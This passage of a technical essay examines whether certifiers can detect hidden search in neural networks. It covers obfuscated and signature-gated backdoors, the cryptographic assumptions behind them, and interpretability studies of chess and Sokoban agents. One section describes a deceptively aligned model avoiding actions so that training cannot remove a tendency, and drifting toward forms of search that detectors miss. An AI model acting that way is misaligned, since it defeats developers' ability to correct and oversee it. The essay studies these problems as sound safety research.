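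If no clean network contains a search and the distance is 0.03, at most 3% of the planted networks can contain one. This holds however hard it is to decide whether a given network belongs to *S*.

Bogdanov and colleagues note that planting their backdoor changes any statistical property of the trained networks by at most the distance between the distributions of networks with and without it. A network that classifies cats and dogs with 99% accuracy therefore loses at most that much accuracy. Applying this to search is an inference, but the bound covers every property of the weights.

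The argument also works in reverse. Suppose someone proved that a dishonest trainer could plant a search in every network it produced, and that the distribution of these networks was within 0.03 of the honest one. At least 97% of honest networks would then contain a search too. This would be an important discovery about honest training, but it wouldn't show that a network containing a search can get past a correct certifier, which would decline to certify nearly every network in the class. The collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues study are a similar case, since nearly every honest matrix already has one.

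If every planted network contains a search and no clean network does, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum. Only a limit on computing time can then keep the certifier from telling planted networks from clean ones. The obfuscated pipeline is an example. If the payload ever gives a different answer from *C*, the clean and planted programs compute different functions, so a correct obfuscator never turns them into the same code. Any result that hides a search among search-free networks must therefore depend on some problem being computationally hard.

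### Efficient certifiers that see only the weights

A certifier with unlimited time could recover a source program from obfuscated code by brute force, so the argument applies only to certifiers with limited computing time.

Only some information beyond the weights helps the certifier. For random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer reveals the random numbers it used, but the secret key exposes the backdoor at once.

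In the obfuscated pipeline, a developer could give the certifier the source program and the random string the obfuscator used. The certifier could then run the obfuscator again and check that it produces exactly the same code. A dishonest developer could not pass this check by declaring *C* as the source, because the planted code computes a different function and no random string would produce it from *C*. But the check reveals the program that obfuscation was meant to protect, so a developer with a trade secret would probably refuse.

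The Alignment Research Center (ARC) draws a related conclusion about deceptive alignment. It judges static detection, in which a defender examines the model without being given any particular input, to be computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions. But ARC also points out that this analysis treats the training process as an adversary. An unconstrained adversary always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic. ARC suggests that a defender might do better by using information about how the model was trained, much as the secret key makes the theoretical problem easy.

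A defender could also wait until the network receives an input and then judge whether that input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues study this version because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a defender who has no input to examine can fail. But a defender has to certify that a network contains no search before the inputs arrive, so this approach replaces certification with monitoring.

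### Which networks the certifier has to accept

A certifier can satisfy the bound by declining all obfuscated code. The share of honest networks this policy excludes depends on how common obfuscation is among honest developers. Suppose all honest networks are free of search, half of them are obfuscated, and a regulator wants a certifier that accepts 90% of honest networks. Even if the certifier accepts every network that is not obfuscated, it must accept 80% of the obfuscated ones. With *δ* at 0.001, it then accepts at least 79.9% of the planted ones. But if only 5% of honest networks are obfuscated, the certifier can decline them all and still accept up to 95% of honest networks. No honest networks are obfuscated today, so the policy excludes none of them.

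The argument would be far more worrying if the clean distribution were the one that ordinary training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* explains why the earlier white-box results avoid this case. Their hidden weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the tester a natural null hypothesis. When a network has several trained layers, they also depend on one another, so changing one affects the signals that reach the next.

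*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* draws a similar conclusion about its own backdoor for modern classifiers. A full proof that the backdoor is undetectable would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and nobody has one. The paper argues that such a proof might have little practical use, since defences that examine the weights already fail against the backdoor in experiments.

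That may be reasonable for deciding whether an attack is dangerous, but it is not enough to rule out a certifier, because the bound on *q*₁ requires a value of *δ* that covers every efficient test, including those not yet invented. An experiment with a few existing defences measures only the advantage of those defences, and a future certifier might do much better. For networks straight from training, no such value of *δ* is currently known.

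### Whether a dormant search counts

In the planted heater controller, the search runs only on inputs that carry the right seed and a valid signature. Someone who cares only about whether a controller searches on typical inputs could say that the certifier is right to accept this one. On that view, the certifier has made no false acceptance, so the argument proves nothing.

A certificate that ignored dormant search would miss deceptive alignment, which is a good reason to count dormant search as search. Counting it is still a choice about what the certificate should promise, since no theorem requires it.

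Whether a search in dead code counts makes little difference, because the certifier has to accept all three circuits in Kalavasis and colleagues' proof at nearly the same rate. If dead code is exempt, the intermediate circuit, whose gate almost certainly never opens, counts as free of search, but the circuit with a working gate still contains a search.

Obfuscation can also hide a search that is in use. For example, it can make the heater controller that scores all eight settings hard to tell apart from the table padded to the same size. This argument requires neither a gate nor a generator, but the two programs always give the same answers. Hiding a search that can change what the network does therefore requires the gated version.

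### The parallel with certifying robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2022 to argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. They imagine an ideal training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, meaning that no small change to an input changes its label. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this algorithm, some classifier has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a perfectly robust one. They add that the argument applies to any robust training algorithm developed in future.

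A network with a planted backdoor is automatically not robust, because every triggered input is an adversarial example. Every undetectable backdoor of this kind is therefore relevant to certifying robustness, but it is relevant to certifying that a network contains no search only if its payload is a search, which excludes most of the known constructions.

The two properties also differ in what a certifier could learn from queries. Robustness depends only on a classifier's outputs on each input. The signature construction works for every training algorithm and hides the backdoor from anyone with black-box access, so it prevents black-box certification of robustness in general. A black-box certifier can't rule out search even without cryptography, because the table and the search give the same answers, so certification depends on what the certifier can learn from the weights.

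With white-box access, the claim about future training algorithms therefore holds only for algorithms that have a white-box undetectable backdoor. Neither the signature construction nor the random-feature constructions provide such a backdoor for arbitrary training.

Bogdanov and colleagues note that, with random Fourier features, an efficient attacker without the key can produce adversarial examples better than the keyholder can. Anyone can check whether such an attack has worked by measuring the change to the input and comparing the two labels. If the attack worked much more often on backdoored networks than on honest ones, it would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore work about as often on honest networks. A certifier that refused to certify either kind as robust would be correct, so this construction does not show that robustness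 is uncertifiable. This is an inference from a brief remark that doesn't cover the random ReLU networks.

The obfuscated pipeline avoids the problem. An honest developer can take a classifier made robust by any method and obfuscate it, and a dishonest developer can add a backdoor before obfuscating. The honest version is robust, up to small conversion errors, and the backdoored one is not, but no efficient test can distinguish them. With this construction, the arguments about robustness and search both hold only if the certifier must accept obfuscated networks.

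The question about dormant search has a counterpart in adversarial robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a 2020 result by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who built classifiers that are robust only against efficient attackers, meaning that adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find one. If a certificate guaranteed only this weaker kind of robustness, a robust classifier with a signature backdoor would still satisfy it against everyone except the keyholder. Ignoring adversarial examples that nobody seems able to find carries the same risk as ignoring a search that nobody seems able to start, which is that someone may hold the key.

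A user can average a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input. The combined classifier is then robust to small changes in the input, whatever the original weights contain, so the user can be sure of robustness without certifying the original network. This method does not work for search, because averaging leaves any search in the weights intact.

### What the argument rules out

Assume that indistinguishability obfuscation and pseudorandom generators are secure. Take any circuit *C* that contains no search and any payload *P* that does. Suppose an efficient certifier, given only the weights, accepts the padded and obfuscated version of *C* with probability *q*. It must then accept the obfuscated version of *C* with *P* behind a gate with probability at least

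*q* − (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + 2^−128).

No efficient certifier can therefore accept most of these clean networks and decline most of the planted ones.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the two kinds of network are indistinguishable. Three steps are inferences: treating the certifier as a test, choosing a table for *C* and a search for *P*, and counting the dormant search as a search. The theorem already covers the first two as special cases, so the main points open to disagreement are how to define search and whether a certifier should have to accept obfuscated networks.

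The bound does not carry over to any other clean distribution. These theorems do not rule out a certifier that accepts 90% of the search-free networks that come straight from training, accepts 1% of those that contain a search, and declines everything that looks obfuscated. Such a certifier would be extremely useful. Ruling it out would require a proof that, among the networks ordinary training produces, no efficient test can separate those with search from those without it.

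## The hardness assumptions behind the barrier

The bound on what a certifier can achieve contains two numbers, *ε*₁ for the obfuscator and *ε*₂ for the pseudorandom generator, and nobody has proved that either is small. A proof for the generator would also settle P versus NP. Cryptographers instead assume that certain problems are hard because years of attempts to solve them have failed. In 2026 AI systems began trying too, and some long-standing beliefs about hardness turned out to be wrong.

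The constructions described so far rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What rests on it | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Signature gate; generator and signature in the obfuscated pipeline | Breaks candidates that use factoring or discrete logarithms, but not hash-based ones as far as anyone knows |
| Learning with errors, and the worst-case lattice problems behind it | Lockable obfuscation; strength of the collision backdoor | No known efficient attack |
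| Continuous learning with errors | Backdoor in random Fourier features | No known efficient attack |
| Planted clique, through sparse PCA | Backdoors in random ReLU networks and noisy image classifiers | No known efficient attack |
| Learning parity with noise | Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) | No known efficient attack |
| Local pseudorandom generators | iO | No known efficient attack |
| Bilinear maps | iO | Breaks it |

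Bilinear maps are secure only if discrete logarithms on certain elliptic curves are hard to compute, and a quantum computer could compute them with Shor's algorithm. The iO construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai needs all of its assumptions to hold, including the one about bilinear maps, so it would be insecure too. But the backdoor proof by Kalavasis and colleagues works with any secure obfuscator, so it would still apply to one that resists quantum attack.

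The planted clique conjecture gives the weakest support. A random graph on *n* points almost never contains a fully connected group of 3 log₂ *n* points, so checking every group of that size reveals a larger planted one in about *n*^(3 log₂ *n*) steps. This search is too slow to be practical but far faster than exponential time. Even if the conjecture is true, backdoors that depend on it have a much smaller security margin than those that depend on lattices.

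### How much hardness obfuscation needs

A typical security proof for iO goes through the program's inputs one at a time, and the attacker's possible advantages at each step add up. Suppose the heater controller reads 644 bits: a 4-bit situation, a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. The proof then has 2^644 steps, so to keep the total advantage below 2^−100, the advantage at each step must stay below 2^−744.

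The proof assumes subexponential hardness because hardness against polynomial-time attackers does not guarantee such small numbers. Subexponential hardness means that, for some constant *c* above zero, attackers running in time 2^(*λ*^*c*) have an advantage of at most 2^(−*λ*^*c*), where *λ* is the security parameter. It is enough to set *λ* to 744^(1/*c*), which is about 550,000 if *c* is 1/2 and about 3 × 10^11 if *c* is 1/4. Both are polynomial in the input length, which is all the theorem requires.

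Cryptographers have always known that some of these assumptions fall short of exponential hardness. In learning parity with noise, the attacker has noisy linear equations in *k* unknowns. The version used for iO puts an error in each equation with probability 1/*k*^*δ*, for some constant *δ* between 0 and 1. An attacker can pick *k* equations at random, hope that none contains an error and solve them. Each attempt succeeds with probability about e^(−*k*^(1−*δ*)). For *k* = 10,000 and *δ* = 1/2, the attack takes around 3 × 10^43 attempts, compared with at least 2^10,000 for trying every possible secret.

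In June, before the surprises of the autumn, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) reported in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* that cryptographers strongly agree that subexponentially secure iO probably exists.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*an*) steps for some constant *a* above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

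2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. It also works when clauses contain any fixed number of variables, and it can count the solutions.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. The table below compares it with *n*^0.99, the exponent of an attack that would still count as very slow. The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the hidden constant to 1.

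| Number of variables | Exponent of the new algorithm | *n*^0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | *n* | 0.90*n* |
| 2^100 | 0.66*n* | 0.50*n* |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13*n* | about 10^−30 × *n* |

For any *c* below 1, *n*^*c* eventually falls far below the new exponent. iO needs its assumptions to hold only for some *c*, such as 1/2 or 1/10, so an algorithm this slow does not threaten it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing the refuted hypothesis with one that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Their hypothesis rules out only algorithms that take time 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) for some constant *ε* above zero, where *L* is the length of the formula. The paper shows that many hardness results survive the change with a small loss in the exponent.

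An attacker would also have to translate a cryptographic problem into 3SAT, which often adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Computational Complexity notes that, for this reason, the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem.

Local pseudorandom generators are an exception. Each output bit depends on so few seed bits that it translates into a few short clauses about the seed, with no new variables. The new algorithm can then decide whether a given string has a seed, which distinguishes the generator's output from random strings. By this inference, the refutation is an attack on one of the assumptions behind iO, but with the same tiny improvement in the exponent. There is no improvement in practice, because Anthropic's version overtakes brute force only at more than 10^10,000 variables, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Models Independently Refute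 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. A structured lattice repeats an algebraic pattern, which makes keys shorter and computation faster. Unstructured lattices have no such pattern for an attacker to exploit. The American encryption and signature standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices made of *k* components of degree *n*.

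The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers, saw the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as *n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*), ignoring polynomial factors, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For fixed *k* this is quasi-polynomial, far less than even the subexponential times that iO must resist. Anthropic found no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, or in classical attacks on mainstream systems of either kind.

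The attack is nevertheless useless against the current standards. Both fix *n* at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*, whereas the speed-up appears as *n* grows. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. The formula gives an alarmingly low 256^8, or 2^64, operations if the polynomial in *k* is set to 1.

The Fourier-feature backdoor, lockable obfuscation and the collision backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* all rely on unstructured lattices, and none of the backdoor theorems depends on structured ones. The proof of the collision backdoor's strength requires only hardness against polynomial-time attackers if the size of the first layer's output grows as some power of the input length. If the output size is fixed, the proof requires subexponential hardness. An attacker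 who used ML-DSA for a signature gate would depend on structured lattices, but could switch to another signature scheme.

*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) gives classical attacks on several families of lattice systems, including FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices. The attacks take time of about 2^(*n*/(2 ln ln *n*)). Since ln ln *n* rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as *n* goes from a thousand to a million, the exponent grows almost as fast as *n*. The paper does not show that any system is weaker at its current size. The method also requires very small secrets and errors, whereas the standard theorem linking learning with errors to worst-case lattice problems uses errors of around √*n* or more.

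In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) derives another classical attack from the 3SAT result. It too would be useful only at astronomical sizes.

### Bilinear maps and the undisclosed weaknesses

A separate discovery may matter more for iO. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details but said that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

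In an advisory three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators to move to post-quantum cryptography and told them to look for older methods, including cryptography based on pairings, the bilinear maps that iO uses. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

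A serious weakness in 256-bit curves would not necessarily invalidate the iO theorem. Pairings already let an attacker move a discrete logarithm from a curve into a finite field, where the number field sieve takes roughly 2^(*λ*^(1/3)) steps for *λ*-bit numbers. This is compatible with the theorem because *c* can be below 1/3. A faster attack of the same general kind would require larger curves, which would make iO even slower. But a polynomial-time attack on every suitable curve would break the construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai. Diamond iO would remain a candidate, though it rests on newer assumptions.

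The discovery also weakens the usual reason for trusting an assumption, which is that people have tried for years to break it and failed. In July, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* described cryptography as a notable exception to the problems that neural networks had solved and said this was not expected to change, but it changed within five months. Human cryptographers may have worked on a problem for thirty years without solving it, while systems that search differently may have worked on it for only a few months.

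### An attack on some local generators

Oded Goldreich's design for a local generator applies one fixed rule to many small groups of seed bits. The groups are meant to be expanding, meaning that the groups in any small collection overlap very little. Benny Applebaum and Pavel Raykov had conjectured that the design is secure for every sufficiently expanding choice of groups when the rule combines the parity of half the bits in a group with the majority of the other half.

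*Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (Hair and Sahai, 2026) shows that this is false. It constructs groups that expand almost perfectly but still allow a polynomial-time test to distinguish the generator's output from random strings nearly every time. An OpenAI model, ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra, discovered the underlying code. The test exploits a pattern hidden in these groups and does not work on randomly chosen ones. Hair and Sahai are confident enough in random groups to base a new encryption scheme on their security and on a further conjecture about hiding the special groups among random ones.

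iO needs only one secure local generator, so its assumption stands. But expansion was one of the main reasons to believe that such generators are secure, and it is now clear that expansion alone is not enough.

### If P equalled NP

A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would do far more damage. Any efficiently computable function would be easy to invert, because checking a proposed input is quick. One-way functions would not exist, so anyone could forge signatures and recover a pseudorandom generator's seed.

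If P = NP, iO would still exist, and in a perfect form, because an obfuscator could efficiently find and output the alphabetically first circuit equivalent to the one it was given.

But hiding a search that changes a network's answers would no longer work. In the obfuscated pipeline, the certifier could determine whether any input opens the gate and, if so, find one. The collision backdoor would stay statistically undetectable, but its key would give no advantage because anyone could find equally good collisions without it.

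A proof that P differs from NP would not establish the barrier either, since the constructions need problems that are hard on typical random instances. One-way functions provide such hardness, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that they follow from subexponentially secure iO and a conjecture that no system for proving logical truths is close to the best possible. Pseudorandom generators follow from one-way functions, so the pipeline could rest on those two assumptions alone.

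### One network of a fixed size

All of these theorems describe what happens as programs and keys grow. For any single network, some fast algorithm gives the right verdict, because either "always accept" or "always decline" is correct. The theorems cannot rule out that algorithm, even though nobody may know which of the two it is. A useful claim about networks of a given size would need actual numbers, for example that no test using 2^80 operations has an advantage above 2^−40. Cryptographers estimate such numbers from the best known attacks.

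An algorithm that counts as efficient in theory can also be too slow to use. A certifier that takes *N*³ steps on a network with *N* weights runs in polynomial time, but for a trillion weights it needs 10^36 steps, which would take about 300 million years at 10^20 steps a second. Conversely, trying every possible key for a collision backdoor takes exponential time, but with 40 input coordinates there are only 2^40 keys, few enough to try them all easily.

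The gap also limits anyone who wants to hide a search. The 644-bit controller needed a security parameter of about 550,000, even under the fairly generous assumption that *c* is 1/2. If the running time of the established iO schemes grows as the tenth power of the security parameter, as Buterin estimates, obfuscating the controller would take more than 10^57 operations. By this rough count, nobody today could build a network large enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

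## Whether ordinary training produces hidden search

The constructions that hide a search from every efficient certifier all need someone to write cryptographic code into a network, which nobody does in ordinary training. Ordinary training would create the same obstacle only if it produced a search and made that search hard for any efficient algorithm to find. Experiments on game-playing networks give good evidence that training can produce search. The evidence that training hides search is much weaker, and most of the theory suggests that it would not hide search in the cryptographic sense.

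### Rigid code and gradual training

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a minor change to the implementation of a cryptographic system can destroy its security. Nearly all known systems rely on exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups and fields. This arithmetic is hard to express in any model that learns from noisy data, and looser designs are almost always insecure.

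Gradient training changes each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the average error, so it tends to build a mechanism only if unfinished versions help. A crude edge detector makes an image classifier a little better, but a signature check with a few wrong gates usually rejects valid signatures along with forged ones, so it helps no more than having no check.

Training also does not push a network toward building a payload behind a locked gate, because a part that never runs receives no gradient. The payload would have to develop because it was useful for something else, and then become locked by accident. This argument does not cover a deceptive network that uses its search during training to work out how to behave well, because that search affects the error.

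### What averages reveal about a parity

Parity functions are a standard example of functions that are easy to compute but that gradient methods struggle to learn. A parity function has a secret subset of the input bits and outputs whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. With *d* input bits there are 2^*d* parities. Someone with slightly more than *d* random labelled examples can usually find the subset by solving linear equations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for *d* = 100. But a guess that is wrong about even one bit of the subset matches the true parity on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than chance.

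*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) trained networks on randomly chosen parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10*d* ReLU units, which is enough to represent any parity on *d* bits. Learning became harder as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The theory of statistical queries explains why. In this theory, a learner queries the average of some quantity over all the data instead of seeing individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance *τ*. If we write bits and labels as 1 and −1, a parity is the product of the bits in its subset. To learn about the secret, the learner has to choose a function *q* of the input, with values between −1 and 1, and query its correlation with the label, meaning the average of *q* times the label.

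Three bits have eight parities, including the empty one, which always outputs 1. Suppose *q* is the majority vote of the three bits. Its correlation is 1/2 with each of the three single-bit parities, −1/2 with the product of all three bits, and 0 with the other four parities. The squared correlations add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1.

The squared correlations between *q* and the parities add up to at most 1 for any *q*, so at most 1/*τ*² parities can have a correlation larger than *τ* with *q*. Zero is an acceptable answer for every other parity, so a learner that receives zero rules out at most 1/*τ*² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is at most a million per query. For 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10^30 parities, so finding the right one could take around 10^24 queries.

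A gradient averaged over the data amounts to one such query for each weight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of this gradient, as the secret parity changes, is at most *G*²/2^*d*, where *G* bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For *d* = 60 bits, the gradient typically varies by no more than about 10^−9 × *G*. Single-precision arithmetic would round away a variation that small in a gradient of size *G*. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network doesn't solve the problem.

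Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a similar limit for gradient descent that averages over all the data and adds a tiny amount of random noise at each step. For large enough *n*, it cannot learn parities on *n* bits in fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps, even if the noise has a variance of only 2^(−*n*/10). At *n* = 300, that is about a billion steps and a variance of about a billionth.

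These results concern a parity chosen at random from a large set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a parity known in advance need not be hard to learn. Parities on a few bits can also be learned, because there are fewer of them. A 100-bit input has 161,700 subsets of three bits but about 1.7 × 10^13 subsets of ten. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy full-batch gradient descent can efficiently learn random parities on *k* bits only if *k* stays fixed as the input grows.

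Like a random parity, a secret key can't be learned gradually, so ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a working signature check or an obfuscated circuit. A search that does improve performance during training may still be hard to recognize.

### Training from a contrived starting point

Abbe and Sandon also proved a result that seems to point the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a polynomial-size network can learn any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, with almost the same accuracy. The theorem's version of SGD updates the weights after each example, so an update can keep details of that example that averaging over many examples would lose. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already noted that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

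The theorem depends on very unusual starting weights. Abbe and Sandon arrange them so that the network works like a computer, with some of the weights serving as memory. Each SGD update writes to this memory as the chosen learning algorithm requires. The starting weights do not depend on the function to be learned, but they already contain a program for learning it.

Ordinary training starts from random weights and usually averages over batches of examples. Abbe and Sandon show that the universality result fails once the batches are large enough. They also prove that SGD fails on parities if its steps are small, its derivatives stay bounded, and its starting weights and updates contain a little random noise. They conjecture that, from random starting weights, no polynomial number of steps is enough to learn functions that a random network cannot already predict slightly better than chance.

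The universality theorem relies on carefully chosen starting weights, which is what an adversary would use, so it is more relevant to planted programs than to ordinary training. It does show that SGD can produce complicated programs from some starting weights. Any argument that ordinary training cannot produce a hidden search must therefore rely on how people actually train, such as the random starting weights, the batches or the noise. An argument based on random starting weights would not cover fine-tuning, which starts from weights produced by earlier training.

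Search can be much easier to learn than a random parity when the training data include its steps. Ma and Sojoudi prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) that gradient training can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search, which follows a path through a graph until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks. Their training data contain a full record of each search. The trained transformer also works on graphs outside its training data, and it writes out every step, so anyone can follow the search.

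A deeper transformer could do part of this work without writing it out. Ma and Sojoudi show that, with the right weights, a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check what is reachable within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps before it chooses where to go, which is 129 steps for ten layers. Their proof that training finds the right weights covers only the two-layer case.

### Hard for people and hard for every algorithm

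ARC agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated cryptographic function, but considers it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside most trained networks, and ARC argues that obfuscation could therefore be a practical obstacle to detecting deceptive alignment.

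This is a reasonable concern, but being hard for people to read is a much weaker property than being hard for every efficient algorithm to analyze. A compressed file looks like random bytes to a person, but any computer can unpack it. Examples labelled by a 100-bit parity also look patternless, but linear algebra recovers the rule almost immediately.

How well people can read a network depends on their tools, which may improve. A claim that no efficient algorithm can read it usually rests on a reduction, which shows that any method for reading the network would also solve a problem that people have good reason to think is hard. Nobody has given such a reduction for finding search in networks that come straight from training.

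An undated essay, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, distinguishes several versions of the detection problem. In the version closest to ordinary training, no adversary has changed the usual distribution of networks, and the task is to determine whether a network drawn from it happens to contain a backdoor. The essay reports a conjecture that this version is easy but gives no argument for it.

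If lattice problems are hard, this kind of hardness can also arise without rigid code or an adversary, as the colliding inputs that Bogdanov and colleagues studied show. But these collisions come from a random layer that training never changes, and they are pairs of inputs rather than a hidden computation.

Informal obfuscation still matters to anyone who needs a certificate now, because a regulator can't use an efficient algorithm that nobody has found. But if the problem is only that current tools are poor, research could solve it, whereas better tools would not remove a cryptographic barrier.

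### A model that influences its own training

A strategic model might make its search harder to find by influencing its own training. ARC notes that in deceptive alignment, when a model misbehaves depends on its own careful reasoning, including about whether it is still in training. A model capable of that reasoning might also work out how its behaviour affects its weight updates.

In reinforcement learning, a model's actions partly determine which situations it encounters and which rewards it receives. If it consistently avoided some kind of action, training would produce little direct evidence about the results of that action. A strategic model could avoid actions in this way to keep a tendency that training would otherwise remove.

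Using the same influence to build a cryptographic lock would be far harder. The model would have to choose outputs whose gradients, after averaging with others in the batch, wrote exact code into its weights. Abbe and Sandon showed that weights can control their own updates very precisely, but they designed those weights by hand and used updates from single examples.

A strategic model might more easily escape particular tools. If developers penalized it whenever a known detector found a search, it could move towards forms of search that the detector missed. Gradient descent could have the same effect without any strategy by the model, since it reinforces whatever avoids the penalty. The resulting search might escape that detector but still be easy for another efficient algorithm to find.

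A model that writes its own training code or selects its own data has more direct ways to interfere with its training. If it used them to plant a backdoor, the model would be the adversary and the training would no longer be ordinary. The theorems about planted backdoors would then apply, provided the model could carry out one of the constructions.

### Search in chess and Sokoban networks

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally uses a neural network to guide a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

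They used two main methods, probing and activation patching. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. It can show that the information is present. Activation patching copies some of the activations from a run on a slightly altered position into a run on the original and measures how the output changes, which can show that the network uses the information.

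Both methods pointed to the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions) carried information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries. Setting just one of them, in this head, to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%.

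Search requires comparing several candidates, so looking ahead along one line of play is not enough. Jenner and colleagues did not test for such comparison. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This is good evidence that the network considers more than one line, but search also requires scoring them against a criterion.

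The evidence for a complete search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They trained probes to read from the network which way the agent would later push a box off each square.

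The directions Bush and colleagues read formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes abandoned one that was blocked. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. When the researchers altered the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it would normally choose, it usually did.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the algorithm in the weights of a similar network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from that square. Some weights extend these paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and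 erase it. Where two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

This fits the definition of search quite well. The competing routes are the candidates, their activations act as scores, and suppression selects one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

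The network's internal criterion also differs slightly from its training objective. Training slightly penalized every step, but the path activations do not measure a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless here, but it is a simple example of the problem Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019.

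The table compares the main measurements with their controls. In the Leela rows, "future move" means the player's next move after the opponent replies.

| Study | Measurement | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Accuracy of a probe for the future move | 92% | 15% on an untrained network |
| Jenner and colleagues | Fall in log odds of the correct move after patching the future move's square in layer 10 | 1.88 | 0.55 for the most important of the other squares |
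| Bush and colleagues | Success in making the agent walk a longer route, third layer | 98.8% | 27.8% with random probes |
| Bush and colleagues | Success in making the agent push a box along a longer route, third layer | 80.6% | 4.1% with random probes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Fall in the share of levels solved after erasing the memory in the 59 path channels | 57.6% | 10.5% for the other 37 channels |

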